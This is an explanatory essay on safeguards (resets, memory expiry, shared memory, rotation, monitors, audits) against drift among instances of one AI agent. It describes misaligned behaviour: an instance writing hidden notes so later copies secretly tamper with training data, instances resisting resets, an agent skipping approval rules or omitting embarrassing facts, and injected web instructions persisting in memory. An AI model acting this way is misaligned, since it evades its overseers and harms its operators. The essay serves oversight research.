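# Memory resets, memory expiry, shared memory and role rotation as ways to keep copies of one AI model from diverging

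## How copies of one model come to differ

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a database or a code editor, so that it can carry out work over many steps. An organization can run many agents on one model. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own *context* (the text the model is currently working from) and often its own memory. The instances start out identical but can come to differ as they accumulate memories of different work. Researchers and developers have proposed four safeguards against this: wiping the memories, letting them expire, sharing them among instances, and rotating instances between roles.

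Suppose a company puts one instance of a model in its sales department and another in internal audit. Neither is retrained, but each keeps notes for three months. The sales instance fills its file with customers' delivery addresses and ordering habits. It has also recorded that discounts above 15 percent need approval from finance, that approval takes two days, that two customers went elsewhere while they waited, and that the sales director has several times made the offer first and sent the approval form afterwards. The audit instance has spent the same months reading those late forms, and its notes list them as control failures. A manager then asks both instances what to do about a customer who wants 18 percent off by this evening. The sales instance drafts the offer and sets a reminder to send the form tomorrow, while the audit instance will not go ahead without the form.

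*Cognitive Cells* (2026), a framework for building systems out of many copies of one small model, gives three reasons why identical copies behave differently. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two copies can reason from the same input to different answers. Copies in different positions receive different tasks and messages. And each copy's memory develops differently. Randomness and task differences are present from the start and need not grow, but memory does grow, so proposals to keep copies alike concentrate on it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model from its instances. Training instils much of what a model knows, so instances with the same weights (the numbers learned in training) should hold similar beliefs. But instances encounter different evidence, which should be able to change their beliefs.

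### Where the state sits

An instance's *state* is whatever it carries forward from its work. State can be kept in the current context, a private memory store, files and code that several instances share, or the model's weights.

The context lasts for one session, meaning one continuous run of an instance. In Managed Agents, a service from the AI developer Anthropic, every session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent built up is gone when the session ends, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Because the context is text, the agent's operator can read it, and an operator who keeps transcripts can turn them into memories later. Some sessions run for a very long time, and the system summarizes older material to make room, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes as irreversible and often lossy. The system may also save activations,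 the model's internal numbers partway through a computation, which only that model can use and people can hardly inspect.

A *memory store* is text or other data, outside the model's weights, that an instance can write in one session and read in later ones. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a store holds up to 2,000 text documents in a folder, which the agent edits with its usual file tools. Developers can also read the whole store and correct or delete any entry. Every change creates a new version. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer, so a developer can undo a bad entry by copying the older text back. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that a log records which agent and session each memory came from. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads, the agent may copy them into its store, and later sessions will treat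 them as trusted memory.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, notes that deleting an entry often leaves in place the summaries and search indexes that other processes have already made from it. Such summaries are common because memory stores accumulate duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. The usual remedy is *consolidation*, or rewriting many records of past work into fewer general lessons. The feature described in Anthropic's *Dreams* reads a store alongside transcripts of past sessions and produces a new, reorganized store, leaving the old one intact so that a developer can reject the result. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the feature can draw on several agents' work at once and so find recurring mistakes that no single agent could see.

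Shared files and code outlast any single session or instance, and some exist to guide agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads an instruction file that a team keeps alongside its code, and a company can install another such file on every employee's machine. A company can also attach one memory store to many instances and give most of them read-only access.

Other shared files are work products. If the sales instance rewrites the template for offers so that the approval box comes last, every instance that later uses the template gets the changed version, even if no memory store mentions the change. Anyone with access to the folder can read the template, and anyone with permission to edit it can change it back, but by then other people and instances may rely on the new version. Ding and colleagues also count open task lists, permissions and login credentials as lasting state,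 along with the agent's actions in the outside world, such as payments or sent messages, which often cannot be undone.

A model's weights persist from one session to the next. Instances normally run on the same weights, so a change to them reaches every instance at once, although an organization can train a small add-on (an adapter) for one deployment and leave the base model alone. Nobody can look up in the weights what an instance learned in March, or delete one lesson from them as one deletes a row from a database. To remove a lesson, an organization can go back to an earlier saved copy, but it then loses whatever else the model has learned since that copy was saved.

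Most agents in use in 2026 keep their weights fixed and learn through text. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write an agent's behavior as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, the probability of each possible next action given the weights $\theta$ and the context $c$. Experience can therefore change what an agent does only by changing its weights or its context. When the weights are fixed, all learning has to go through the context (*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, 2026). In the usual process, described in *Route to Remember* (2026), the system extracts key points from a conversation as plain sentences, stores them outside the model, retrieves the relevant ones when a new request arrives, and inserts them into the prompt. The agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, learned from verdicts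 on its own results and from later corrections while its weights stayed fixed.

Developers have reasons to leave the weights alone, since retraining a model while it is in use takes a lot of computing, can erase older abilities, and is hard to reverse. Research on it is advancing anyway. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) comments on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model adjusts its own weights, and Mirtaheri and colleagues test agents that learn through both routes. An instance whose weights changed in use would carry part of its history in them, where no one could read it.

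### Which differences matter

Many of the differences between the sales and audit instances are harmless, and they are the reason the company lets the instances keep notes. The sales instance has the delivery addresses, and the audit instance has a good method for searching the ledger. An agent that has learned how a database is laid out can answer later questions with far fewer queries, and the copies don't all need to know the layout of every database.

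The safeguards also target differences in priorities, as when the sales instance puts closing the deal above the approval rule and the audit instance does the reverse. Instances may also come to differ in how readily they break a rule that is slow or inconvenient. A third target is loyalty to a unit, as when the sales instance leaves out of a report something that would embarrass the sales team.

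Both sorts of difference are recorded as ordinary sentences in the same file, and a harmless entry can turn harmful. Ding and colleagues sort stored items by how directly they affect action. The agent reasons over a fact as evidence, follows a preference as a standing instruction, and can run a stored skill directly. They describe a user's preference for fast checkout that builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to skip the confirmation step on a purchase.

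*The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of notes that agents write for themselves, grades notes by breadth, from level 0 (one action on one occasion) to level 4 (a general permission). It separately examines notes about priorities, which can act as standing goals. In the sales instance's file, a note that the director approved one customer's discount on March 3, after the offer had gone out, would be at level 0. The same event could instead lead the instance to write that approval can follow the offer, which would be near level 4.

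### Divergence and group shift

*Divergence among instances* means growing differences in belief, habit or aim between copies that began identical. *Group shift* means that all the instances move together away from their tested starting behaviour, which can happen even while they agree with one another completely. Group shift is measured against a *tested state*, which is a saved version of a model and its memory whose behaviour someone has examined and that the organization can return its instances to.

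Suppose that in testing the model let through 2 improper discounts in every 100. A year later, half of the company's instances let through none and the other half let through 4. The instances have diverged, but the group has not shifted, because the average is still 2. If every instance let through 10 instead, an auditor who compared the instances only with one another would find nothing wrong, even though the whole group had moved far from the test result. Divergence and group shift can also happen together, since divergence is the spread of the instances around their average and group shift is the distance between that average and the test result.

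*Cognitive Cells* compares copies of one AI model to voltmeters of one factory model. Averaging the readings of many such voltmeters cancels their random errors but leaves the calibration error they all share. Copies of an AI model share their weights and may also share files, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

A safeguard can therefore reduce divergence without correcting group shift, or the reverse. If the company replaces its three strangest instances with copies of a typical one, divergence falls, but the group shift remains if the typical instance has also moved since testing. A new instruction to all instances might bring the average back to 2 but leave them as far apart as before.

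### The four safeguards and the disputes about them

A *reset* clears an instance's current context and private memory store and restarts it from a tested state. Shared files and code stay as they are unless the organization restores them too.

*Expiry* removes individual entries from memory stores using a rule based on criteria such as age, disuse or poor results. It does not change the weights or the current context.

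A *canonical memory* is a shared memory store that counts as correct when instances' own records disagree with it. It replaces or overrides their private stores, but each instance still has its own context.

*Rotation* moves instances between roles on a schedule so that none stays in one for long. It deletes nothing, but it changes which tasks and shared files an instance works with, and therefore what enters its context and memory store from then on.

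People who favour one or another of these safeguards disagree on four questions.

The value of safeguards against divergence depends on how much memory changes a model's behavior. If training determines how a model behaves and its notes add little beyond facts, divergence is a small problem and none of the safeguards is worth much trouble. If a few sentences in a file can outweigh training, clearing the file matters a great deal, and so does anything the clearing misses.

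Each safeguard can also make an instance less competent. A reset that removes the sales instance's habit with approval forms also erases the delivery addresses from its memory. But an instance that is never reset may gradually change in ways the other copies don't.

Competition might gradually lead companies to give up resets. A company that resets its agents' memories every month competes with rivals that don't, and its own managers may ask for exceptions.

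A shared memory might stop divergence, or it might keep a company's instances consistent with one another while they all drift away from the behaviour the company tested.

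## The case for wiping memory and restarting from a tested state

The idea of resetting copies before they can drift predates language-model agents. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed it for *brain emulations*, hypothetical software models of particular human brains, detailed enough to do the work those people could do. An operator could save an emulation and run many copies of it at once, much as a company now runs many instances of one model. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman framed the wider argument about groups of copies in terms of intelligent software in general.

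### Save, test, copy, replace

Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, so testers can learn about all the copies by examining a few. They can put these few through long psychological tests and staged situations, and watch the emulation software directly as it runs. The tests may well change the copies tested, but the saved version stays as it was.

Once the testers are satisfied, the organization makes as many working copies as it needs. Shulman accepts that each copy's experiences could change its values, so he proposes that the operator delete each copy after a brief period of work and start a fresh one from the same saved state. Changes then have little time to build up, and the test results for the saved state remain roughly true of every working copy. Shulman imagines billions of copies staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with no ideological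 drift.

The obvious cost is that each copy loses whatever it learned on the job. Shulman's answer is to take new snapshots. If a job requires background knowledge, one emulation acquires it, the operator saves that emulation in its trained condition, and copies of the new snapshot each carry out a short piece of the job. In the company with the sales and audit instances, one audit instance might spend a week working out how to search the ledger. The company would save its memory store at that point, and every later audit instance would start with the method already in its notes. (Robin Hanson replied, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that brief copies of one central emulation would still adapt less well to different tasks.)

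Shulman introduced the snapshots as a way to raise output, in a passage about copying workers at their most alert, and did not work out how they fit with the testing of loyalties. They complicate that testing because a new snapshot is no longer the state the testers examined. If the audit instance also picked up the belief that late approval forms are normal, every copy will start with that belief, and each reset will restore it. An organization that wants to keep both the instance's knowledge and the assurance that testing provides has to test each new snapshot before using it.

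In Shulman's paper, resets also serve to protect secrets. Two countries that distrust each other might admit a joint inspection team of emulations if the team were regularly reset to a saved state, because the inspectors could not then leave with any memory of what they had seen. A company might likewise want to reset an instance that has read its payroll records.

Deleting a copy of a person requires either that copy's cooperation or force. Shulman therefore builds the argument around what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks suitable people exist, because someone who identifies with a pattern of memories and character, wherever it runs, might see replacement by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. Wiping a language-model agent's notes leaves the model itself intact, so the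 sacrifice is smaller, if there is one at all. But Shulman's copies accept being reset, while an AI instance that had acquired its own aims might try to avoid it.

### Fitting the reset to the task

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They ask whether an institution run by such systems could pursue one set of goals for millions of years. Storing the goals is easy because computers can correct random errors in stored data almost perfectly. It is harder to keep a system's values fixed while it learns, which it must do to stay useful. Values kept in a separate file that learning never changes would be safe. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AI values are too, learning something new could change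 them.

Constantly resetting everything would keep copies from diverging, but Finnveden and colleagues say it is incompatible with acting competently in the world. They instead propose giving the most control to systems that have changed little since testing and closely monitoring those that have to learn a great deal.

Tasks that need little background get frequent resets. An instance that checks one invoice against one order doesn't need to remember last month's invoices. Short runs also make testing more informative, because testers only have to cover short histories. A team can simulate one working day thousands of times, with different things going wrong, but could hardly do that for a working year. Resets keep an instance within the range of situations that someone has tested. This may be the best argument for them, and it holds even if nobody knows how fast instances drift.

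An AI engineer that must work on one design for months can't work this way. Finnveden and colleagues would let such a system keep what it has learned, retest it regularly, and have copies that have spent much less time on the subject approve each new idea or design. These supervisors won't always know whether a step is the best one, but they may be able to stop a catastrophic one, especially with tools for reading the system's internal computations. In the company, a fresh instance with no sales notes could read the 18 percent offer before it goes out. Even without knowing anything about the customer, it would know that discounts above 15 percent need approval.

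They also propose a procedure that would close the gap in the snapshot idea. For each skill a job requires, the institution looks for the smallest change that would give a trusted system that skill, then tests the changed system thoroughly before relying on it. If many copies need the same information, a few receive it first, and testers check whether it has altered those copies' goals. The information might also alter the testers, but Finnveden and colleagues think it would be enough for a few unaffected testers to raise the alarm. The institution would then reset both the tested systems and the testers.

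For high-stakes decisions and unforeseen situations, the institution starts completely reset copies and gives them only the information they need to decide. Whoever writes the briefing can steer the verdict, so several copies receive different summaries, with the evidence in different orders, and some of them advise on how to brief the others. If the verdict changes with the order of the arguments, the institution has reason to distrust it.

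A majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds can correct drift that is effectively random, but it can't correct a shift that the whole group shares. Fresh copies work better against a shared shift, provided that the briefing doesn't shift them too.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that all this is feasible, but they assume a rich institution that will pay heavily for stability and has no serious rivals, which does not describe a company in a competitive market. They also warn that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might have morally important interests too. They leave open whether AI systems do have such interests, and suggest only that it might be possible to design systems that resets do not harm.

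### Resets for language models

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, brought resets into the discussion of language-model agents with long-term memory in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). He uses *memetic spread* to mean that a disposition that is rare at first becomes more common or more powerful because instances pass it on through memory.

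In his main example, an AI working inside the company that built it sometimes notices that it dislikes how the company treats AI systems. It usually does something trivial about this, but occasionally it writes a striking note in a memory store that people cannot read, so that later instances will care too. Over many sessions, the concern could become strong enough that instances secretly tamper with the next model's training data.

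Mallen gives a general reason to expect dangerous aims to spread more than harmless ones. An instance with a long-term aim has a motive to write notes that pass it on, because later instances that share the aim will work toward it. An instance that only wants to finish its current task gains nothing by influencing later ones. A dangerous aim may be too rare to show up in tests before release. Testers can fill a memory store with invented notes, but they can't reproduce a long chain of sessions in which each note influenced the next.

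Mallen points out that the AI in this story did not start out badly misaligned, so the company can nearly always return it to its initial state. He suggests making a deployment depend less on its past by keeping several independent memory stores, running some instances with no memory at all, periodically deleting long-term memory, and, if the company keeps training the weights during use, returning to earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

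Deleting memory and restoring a checkpoint are true resets, and they counter both divergence between instances and shifts in the whole group. Splitting memory into separate stores instead limits a bad note to the instances attached to one store. This makes it harder for the whole group to shift, but it may increase divergence because instances attached to different stores can grow apart.

Mallen does not include any of these among the measures that he expects to cost little capability. He names three others as possibly removing much of the risk at minor cost:

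- using the AI itself to look for trouble, for instance by asking it whether the memory shows signs of a spreading aim;
- repeating alignment audits throughout the deployment;
- adding a monitor, a copy of the model that checks the working instances' actions without access to their memories.

He acknowledges a weakness in each. An instance that has come to agree with a bad note may not report it. Repeated audits need people, who may be busy with the next model. A monitor without the memories may not know enough to recognize a bad action, and it takes more compute because it can't reuse the working instance's computation. Still, the monitor provides part of the benefit of a reset while the working instances keep their knowledge. This is close to what Finnveden and colleagues recommend for tasks with a lot of background.

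In May 2025, Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear concrete example. There is now at least a mild one. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, describes how one agent's reluctance to do part of a research task spread to others through a shared notebook and went unnoticed for three days. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* called spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. The remedies it mentions are targeted controls, continual auditing and giving models a more stable character. Concern about memory has grown, but the people who raised it have not made resets their first recommendation.

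### How often to reset

A company that uses resets has to choose how often to reset. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show what that choice depends on.

Suppose we measure an instance's behavior on a scale where the tested state is 0, and each step of work, say one day, moves it by a random amount with mean zero and variance $s^2$, independently of earlier steps and of other instances. After $t$ steps, the instance's deviation from the tested state has variance $s^2t$, and the difference between two such instances has variance $2s^2t$. The variance of this difference grows without limit if the instances are never reset, but resetting both every $T$ steps keeps it at or below $2s^2T$.

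Each reset costs $L$, the price of relearning what the instance knew, which comes to $L/T$ per step. Deviation does harm too: $c$ per step for each unit of squared deviation from the tested state. The expected squared deviation climbs from 0 just after a reset to $s^2T$ just before the next, so it averages $s^2T/2$. The total cost per step for one instance is

$$C(T) = \frac{L}{T} + \frac{cs^2T}{2},$$

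which is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2L}{cs^2}}.$$

With $L = 50$ and $cs^2 = 1$, the best interval is 10 steps, at a cost of 10 per step. Resetting twice or half as often raises the cost only to 12.5, so a rough estimate of the interval is good enough. The amount of relearning matters more than the exact interval. If a tested snapshot preserved most of the instance's knowledge and reduced $L$ from 50 to 2, the best interval would fall to 2 steps and the cost per step would fall from 10 to 2, not counting the cost of testing the snapshot. Shulman's snapshots would thus make frequent resets practical. The formula also gives short intervals for jobs with little to relearn, which matches the advice in *AGI and Lock-in*.

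The calculation gives the wrong interval if drift is steady. Suppose that the sales director tells every sales instance each day that approval forms are a formality, and that each instance moves by the same amount $\mu$ in the same direction at every step. Squared deviation is then $\mu^2t^2$, which grows much faster than $s^2t$ over a long run. With $L = 50$, $c\mu^2 = 1$ and no randomness, the best interval is about 4 steps. A company that kept to 10 would lose about 38 per step instead of 18. It might not notice, because the instances shift as a group without diverging from one another. Each reset returns them to the tested state, but the director is still there, so the drift begins again. The instances are on average $\mu T/2$ away from the tested state for as long as the company runs them.

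A single incident can also change an instance all at once. Mallen says that misaligned values could spread gradually or suddenly, and an agent that copies hidden instructions from a web page into its notes is changed from then on. If the incident is equally likely at any point between resets, the next reset is on average half an interval away, or 5 steps in the example, and the agent can send a payment in one step. The instance may also have written to shared files, which wiping its memory does not change. A company needs a way to notice sudden changes and reset the instance immediately, because scheduled resets only limit how long an unnoticed change can last.

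### Faithful copies of a bad state

The calculation treats the tested state as ideal, with zero deviation and no harm. But a reset restores whatever the saved state contains, including any flaws.

Shulman himself wrote that the same ranks of identical officials could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", which he counts as an existential risk. Finnveden and colleagues explain why such a regime might outlast earlier ones. Dictatorships have often fallen because soldiers or security forces stopped supporting them, and others changed course when a leader died and the successor had different views. AI systems need not die, and an institution could reset them before any doubts took hold. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, imagines software that returns a whole community of digital people to an earlier state whenever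 someone new takes power or a different religion becomes dominant. He finds this disturbing but notes that the same software could permanently protect human rights.

Even when no tyrant is involved, a reset can erase learning along with corruption. An instance may change its mind because someone manipulated it or because it came across a good argument that its makers had missed, and a wipe removes both changes. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can suppress all kinds of change in values, including changes through reflection that many people would want. An institution that feared drift enough could go further and stop philosophical inquiry altogether, or even technological progress, so that its systems never faced a question their original values couldn't settle.

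Shulman's response is to shape the first emulations with great care, using selection, testing and cultivation to make them benevolent. That is sensible, but it relies on the testers' judgment, and they can't test for a mistake they share. Finnveden and colleagues offer a better answer when they suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They think some stability of this sort may even be necessary to prevent someone from locking in bad values later.

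For a company, this means separating changes to an instance from changes to the tested state. Suppose the sales instance loses customers for three months and concludes that the two-day approval rule is a mistake. The company can still wipe the instance's memory on schedule, but someone should read its reasons first, and that person or a superior should be able to change the rule and approve a new tested state. Otherwise the next instance will take another three months to reach the same conclusion. And if the tested model lets through 2 improper discounts in every 100, resets will keep the rate near 2 in 100, even for instances that had learned to let none through.

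In a company, such mistakes are usually correctable because managers, customers and courts are outside the system and can force a change. The totalitarian case is much worse because the people who control the saved state may also control every approved way of changing it. Resets make an organization's AI systems more obedient to whoever chooses the starting point, so the case for resets is strongest where other people can inspect and overrule that choice.

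## The case for keeping memory but expiring and auditing it

If the sales instance's habit of sending approval forms late comes from one sentence in a text file, someone could delete that sentence and keep the rest of the file. People who prefer this approach think a full wipe deletes more than it needs to. They think an instance can safely keep its memory as long as there is a limit on how much the memory can change the instance, and people can read what it has stored and undo any change.

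### Bounded and legible updates

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of posts about agents that keep learning after release, Subramani, Arike and colleagues tie the risk to how such an agent stores what it learns. Updates are *bounded* if they can take the agent only a limited distance from the version its developer tested, and *legible* if people can read them. Both are matters of degree. An agent that retrains its own weights every night could in principle move any distance from the tested version, and nobody could look up how it had changed. The sales instance, by contrast, still runs on the weights the company tested, and what it has learned is in a file its manager can read.

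If each instance keeps its notes in a readable file, a monitor can notice when the same worrying idea appears in many instances' notes. If an instance's behavior strays too far, the operator can remove the file to restore the tested model. A company that normally edits memories can therefore still reset an instance when it can't find the entry responsible.

Storing memory as plain text isn't enough to make it legible. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post in the sequence, also considers whether people can follow how the agent finds its memories and whether its written reasoning mentions the ones it uses. If the reasoning doesn't mention them, someone reading the memory file can see what the agent stored but not which memories affected its behavior. The post describes Claude Code as close to ideal because the agent has to take a visible step to write a memory and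 people can freely edit the result.

The same post accepts that weights will store some memories more efficiently. It cites Steven Byrnes, who has argued that open-ended learning is impossible without changing the weights. An ordinary office agent arguably doesn't need open-ended learning, so text memory may suit a sales department better than it suits a research laboratory.

### Rules for deciding what expires

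The simplest rule gives every entry a fixed lifetime. If the lifetime is 28 days, a note from March 1 that a customer's warehouse is closed for repairs disappears on March 29, whether or not the repairs are finished. When GitHub gave its programming assistant a memory, it announced this lifetime as a way to keep out stale information (*Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview*, 2026). The rule requires no judgment about content, and it removes any bad entry within four weeks unless an instance writes it again.

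Under a disuse rule, an entry lasts for as long as the agent keeps using it. Current documentation from GitHub describes the 28 days this way: Copilot deletes an entry that has gone unused for that long, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot checks an entry and uses it. A more gradual version, which Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, take from earlier work, gives each entry a weight

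$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the agent last retrieved the entry, $\eta$ sets the pace of forgetting and $\kappa$ its shape. With $\eta = 30$ days and $\kappa = 1$, an entry keeps 37 percent of its weight after 30 unused days and 14 percent after 60. If the system drops entries below 20 percent, this one lasts about 48 days. With $\kappa = 2$ it would fade more slowly at first and then faster, and last about 38. Notes on a customer who orders every week stay, while notes on one who has left fade away. Ding and colleagues caution that many systems only rank a faded entry lower, so the right query can still bring it back.

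Another possibility is to judge a record by the work it has gone into. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, delete a record if the agent has retrieved it more than $n$ times and

$$\frac{1}{f}\sum_{m=1}^{f}\Phi_m \le \beta,$$

where $f$ is the number of retrievals, $\Phi_m$ is an evaluator's score for the $m$th task that used the record, and $\beta$ is the pass mark. Suppose $n$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0.5. A sales tip that the instance has used in 8 negotiations, 2 of them successful, averages 0.25 and goes. A tip that failed both times the instance tried it stays for now, because two failures could be bad luck.

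A newer record can also displace an older one that it contradicts. If finance raises the discount limit from 15 percent to 20, the new note should remove the old one, or the instance may find both and follow either. But the system first has to detect the conflict. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) explains that a separate service for sorting out stored memories would have been complex and expensive at GitHub's scale. Instead, each memory about a codebase cites the lines of code that support it, and the agent reads those lines before using the memory. If they contradict it, the agent is supposed to store a corrected version. GitHub tested this by planting false memories, and in every case the agents found the contradiction and corrected the entry. Memory also helped in a trial with real users, where developers accepted 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed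 changes when it had memory and 83 percent when it didn't.

The check works because Copilot can read the code that a memory cites. Copilot also stores users' preferences, and it has to judge for itself whether those still apply. The sales instance's note about the discount limit could cite the finance policy, much as a Copilot memory cites code. Its note that the director doesn't mind late forms could cite only past occasions, though all of those did happen.

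### What deletion did to three agents

Xiong and colleagues tried the disuse and poor-results rules on three agents, mostly using the small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one predicted a path for a self-driving car (2,000 tasks) and one identified attacks on networked devices (1,200 tasks). Each memory record paired a past task with what the agent had done. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar records as examples.

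The first experiments varied what went into memory. Agents that stored everything did no better than agents that kept only their 100 or 180 starting records, and often did worse. They scored 13.0 percent against 16.9 on health records and 32.5 against 40.5 on driving, while both groups scored about 60 on network attacks. Scores rose to 38.9 on health records, 50.9 on driving and 63.3 on network attacks when a strict evaluator, standing in for a careful human, checked each result against the known right answer and admitted only correct work. Selection mattered because the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent copied the old output, including its mistakes. Those copied mistakes could then enter memory too.

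The researchers then added deletion, using either the strict evaluator or a language model to judge both new and old records. The scores are percentages of tasks done correctly.

| Judge and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no deletion | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Language model, disuse | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Language model, poor results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
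| Language model, both rules | 29.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 |
| Strict evaluator, no deletion | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict evaluator, disuse | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Strict evaluator, poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Strict evaluator, both rules | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |

Deleting unused records shrank the memories by 60 to 85 percent and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points, so most of what these agents had stored was redundant. Deleting records based on their results helped all three agents when the strict evaluator was used, but it lowered the network agent's performance by more than 7 points when a language model was the evaluator. The language model lacked enough knowledge of the tasks and sometimes rejected good examples.

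All these scores measure competence, so a company that wants to prevent drift has to check what its own evaluator rewards. In the sales department, it would probably count closed deals. The note that approval can come after the offer helps close deals, so deleting notes based on results would keep it and might remove a note about waiting for finance. If the evaluator also checked the dates on the forms, the first note would be deleted and the second kept.

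### Undoing a change

A bad entry that survives these rules does less harm if the company can reverse it. With the log and saved versions in Anthropic's Managed Agents, a developer can undo what one bad session wrote and keep everything the instance learned in other sessions. The developer can also remove the bad text from the version history. But Anthropic guarantees most old versions for only 30 days, so if a habit took three months to form, the last version without it may be gone.

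Switching memory off can leave stored memories in place. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a switch that stops Copilot from storing or reading facts about a codebase but does not delete the existing facts.

Rollback is rare in research systems. Ding and colleagues found some form of it in 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, while 269 covered memory retrieval. The 27 include both easy cases, such as reverting a stored fact, and harder ones, such as undoing a half-finished task or reversing a payment.

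### Comparing memory with a fixed record

Version history helps only after someone has noticed a problem. Lam and colleagues propose a design called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) that would detect and correct gradual change, but they report no experiments on it. The instance works from a memory it can rewrite, while a separate log that nobody can alter keeps its original observations. The system periodically corrects the working memory against the log. In their example of gradual change, a user likes mildly spicy food. One summary drops "mildly", a later one says the user loves spicy food, and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings.

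They define drift after $T$ updates as

$$\delta(M_T, K_{\text{true}}) = 1 - \text{sim}\big(E(M_T), E(K_{\text{true}})\big).$$

$M_T$ is the current memory, $K_{\text{true}}$ is what the memory should contain, and $E$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity, sim, is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction, so a perfect memory has a drift of 0. Nobody has $K_{\text{true}}$, so in practice the log takes its place.

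If each update adds at most $\varepsilon$ of error, $T$ updates add at most $T\varepsilon$. Correcting the memory every $N$ updates limits the total to $N\varepsilon$ plus any error the correction leaves. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a thousand uncorrected updates could produce a drift of 1, while a correction every 50 updates would limit it to 0.05 plus the leftover error. $N$ limits drift as the interval between resets does, but the instance keeps what it has learned. The guarantee depends on the correction working about equally well however long the instance has been running.

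A low drift score doesn't show that an instance behaves well. "Get approval before the offer" and "get approval after the offer" share nearly all their words, so $E$ may place them close together. The log also records what happened, including the director's late forms, so a memory could match it exactly and still lead the instance to send forms late.

SSGM has a separate defense for this, a set of protected core facts. The system checks each new entry against them before storing it and rejects any entry that contradicts one. If the approval rule is a core fact, the system should reject the general note that approval can follow the offer. It would still accept a plain account of what the director did on March 3, because that account doesn't contradict the rule.

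### Finding the memory that changed an action

An auditor who finds a doubtful note also needs to know whether it affects what the agent does. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by stopping an agent just before an action and letting it continue twice, once with its retrieved memories intact and once with one of them rewritten to remove the suspect instruction. It then checks whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded. Because agents behave somewhat randomly, it runs each comparison three times and takes the majority result. In the company, an auditor could rewrite the note about late approval and see whether the instance still sends the offer without the form.

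Replaying every memory like this is too slow for live use, so Pan and colleagues trained a small model to predict the results before the agent acts. They tested it on three collections of planted memories, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. When they allowed false alarms on 10 percent of the harmless memories, the small model caught 67, 73 and 55 percent of the harmful ones. Claude Opus 5, given the same information and a few worked examples, caught 53, 56 and 40 percent.

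In the hardest collection, only about 4 percent of the memories were harmful, so at that setting roughly four flags in five would be false alarms. With so many false alarms, deleting every flagged memory would be a poor choice, but the system rewrites them and tries to preserve their useful content. In one live test, planted memories hijacked 47 percent of tasks with no defense, 18 percent when a language model read the memories first, and 5 percent with DriftGuard. DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task.

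These results concern planted memories, and habits that grow out of ordinary work may be harder to detect. The method also examines one memory at a time, so it does not measure how several memories act together.

### Popular habits and rare rules

A memory's age is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Hidden instructions from a web page can do damage within a minute of being stored, while a five-year-old rule about customs papers may still be right.

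Disuse can be a worse guide to which notes should expire. Suppose the sales instance has learned from one bad experience to call the legal department before shipping a certain chemical abroad, and such orders arrive at random about once a year. Under a 28-day disuse rule, the chance that the next order arrives before the note expires is $1 - e^{-28/365}$, or about 7 percent. The instance uses its note about late forms every day, so that one never expires. Expiry by disuse keeps the notes an instance uses routinely, whether they are good or bad. It can even increase divergence, because instances in different roles lose the rarely used rules they share and keep the routines specific to their roles.

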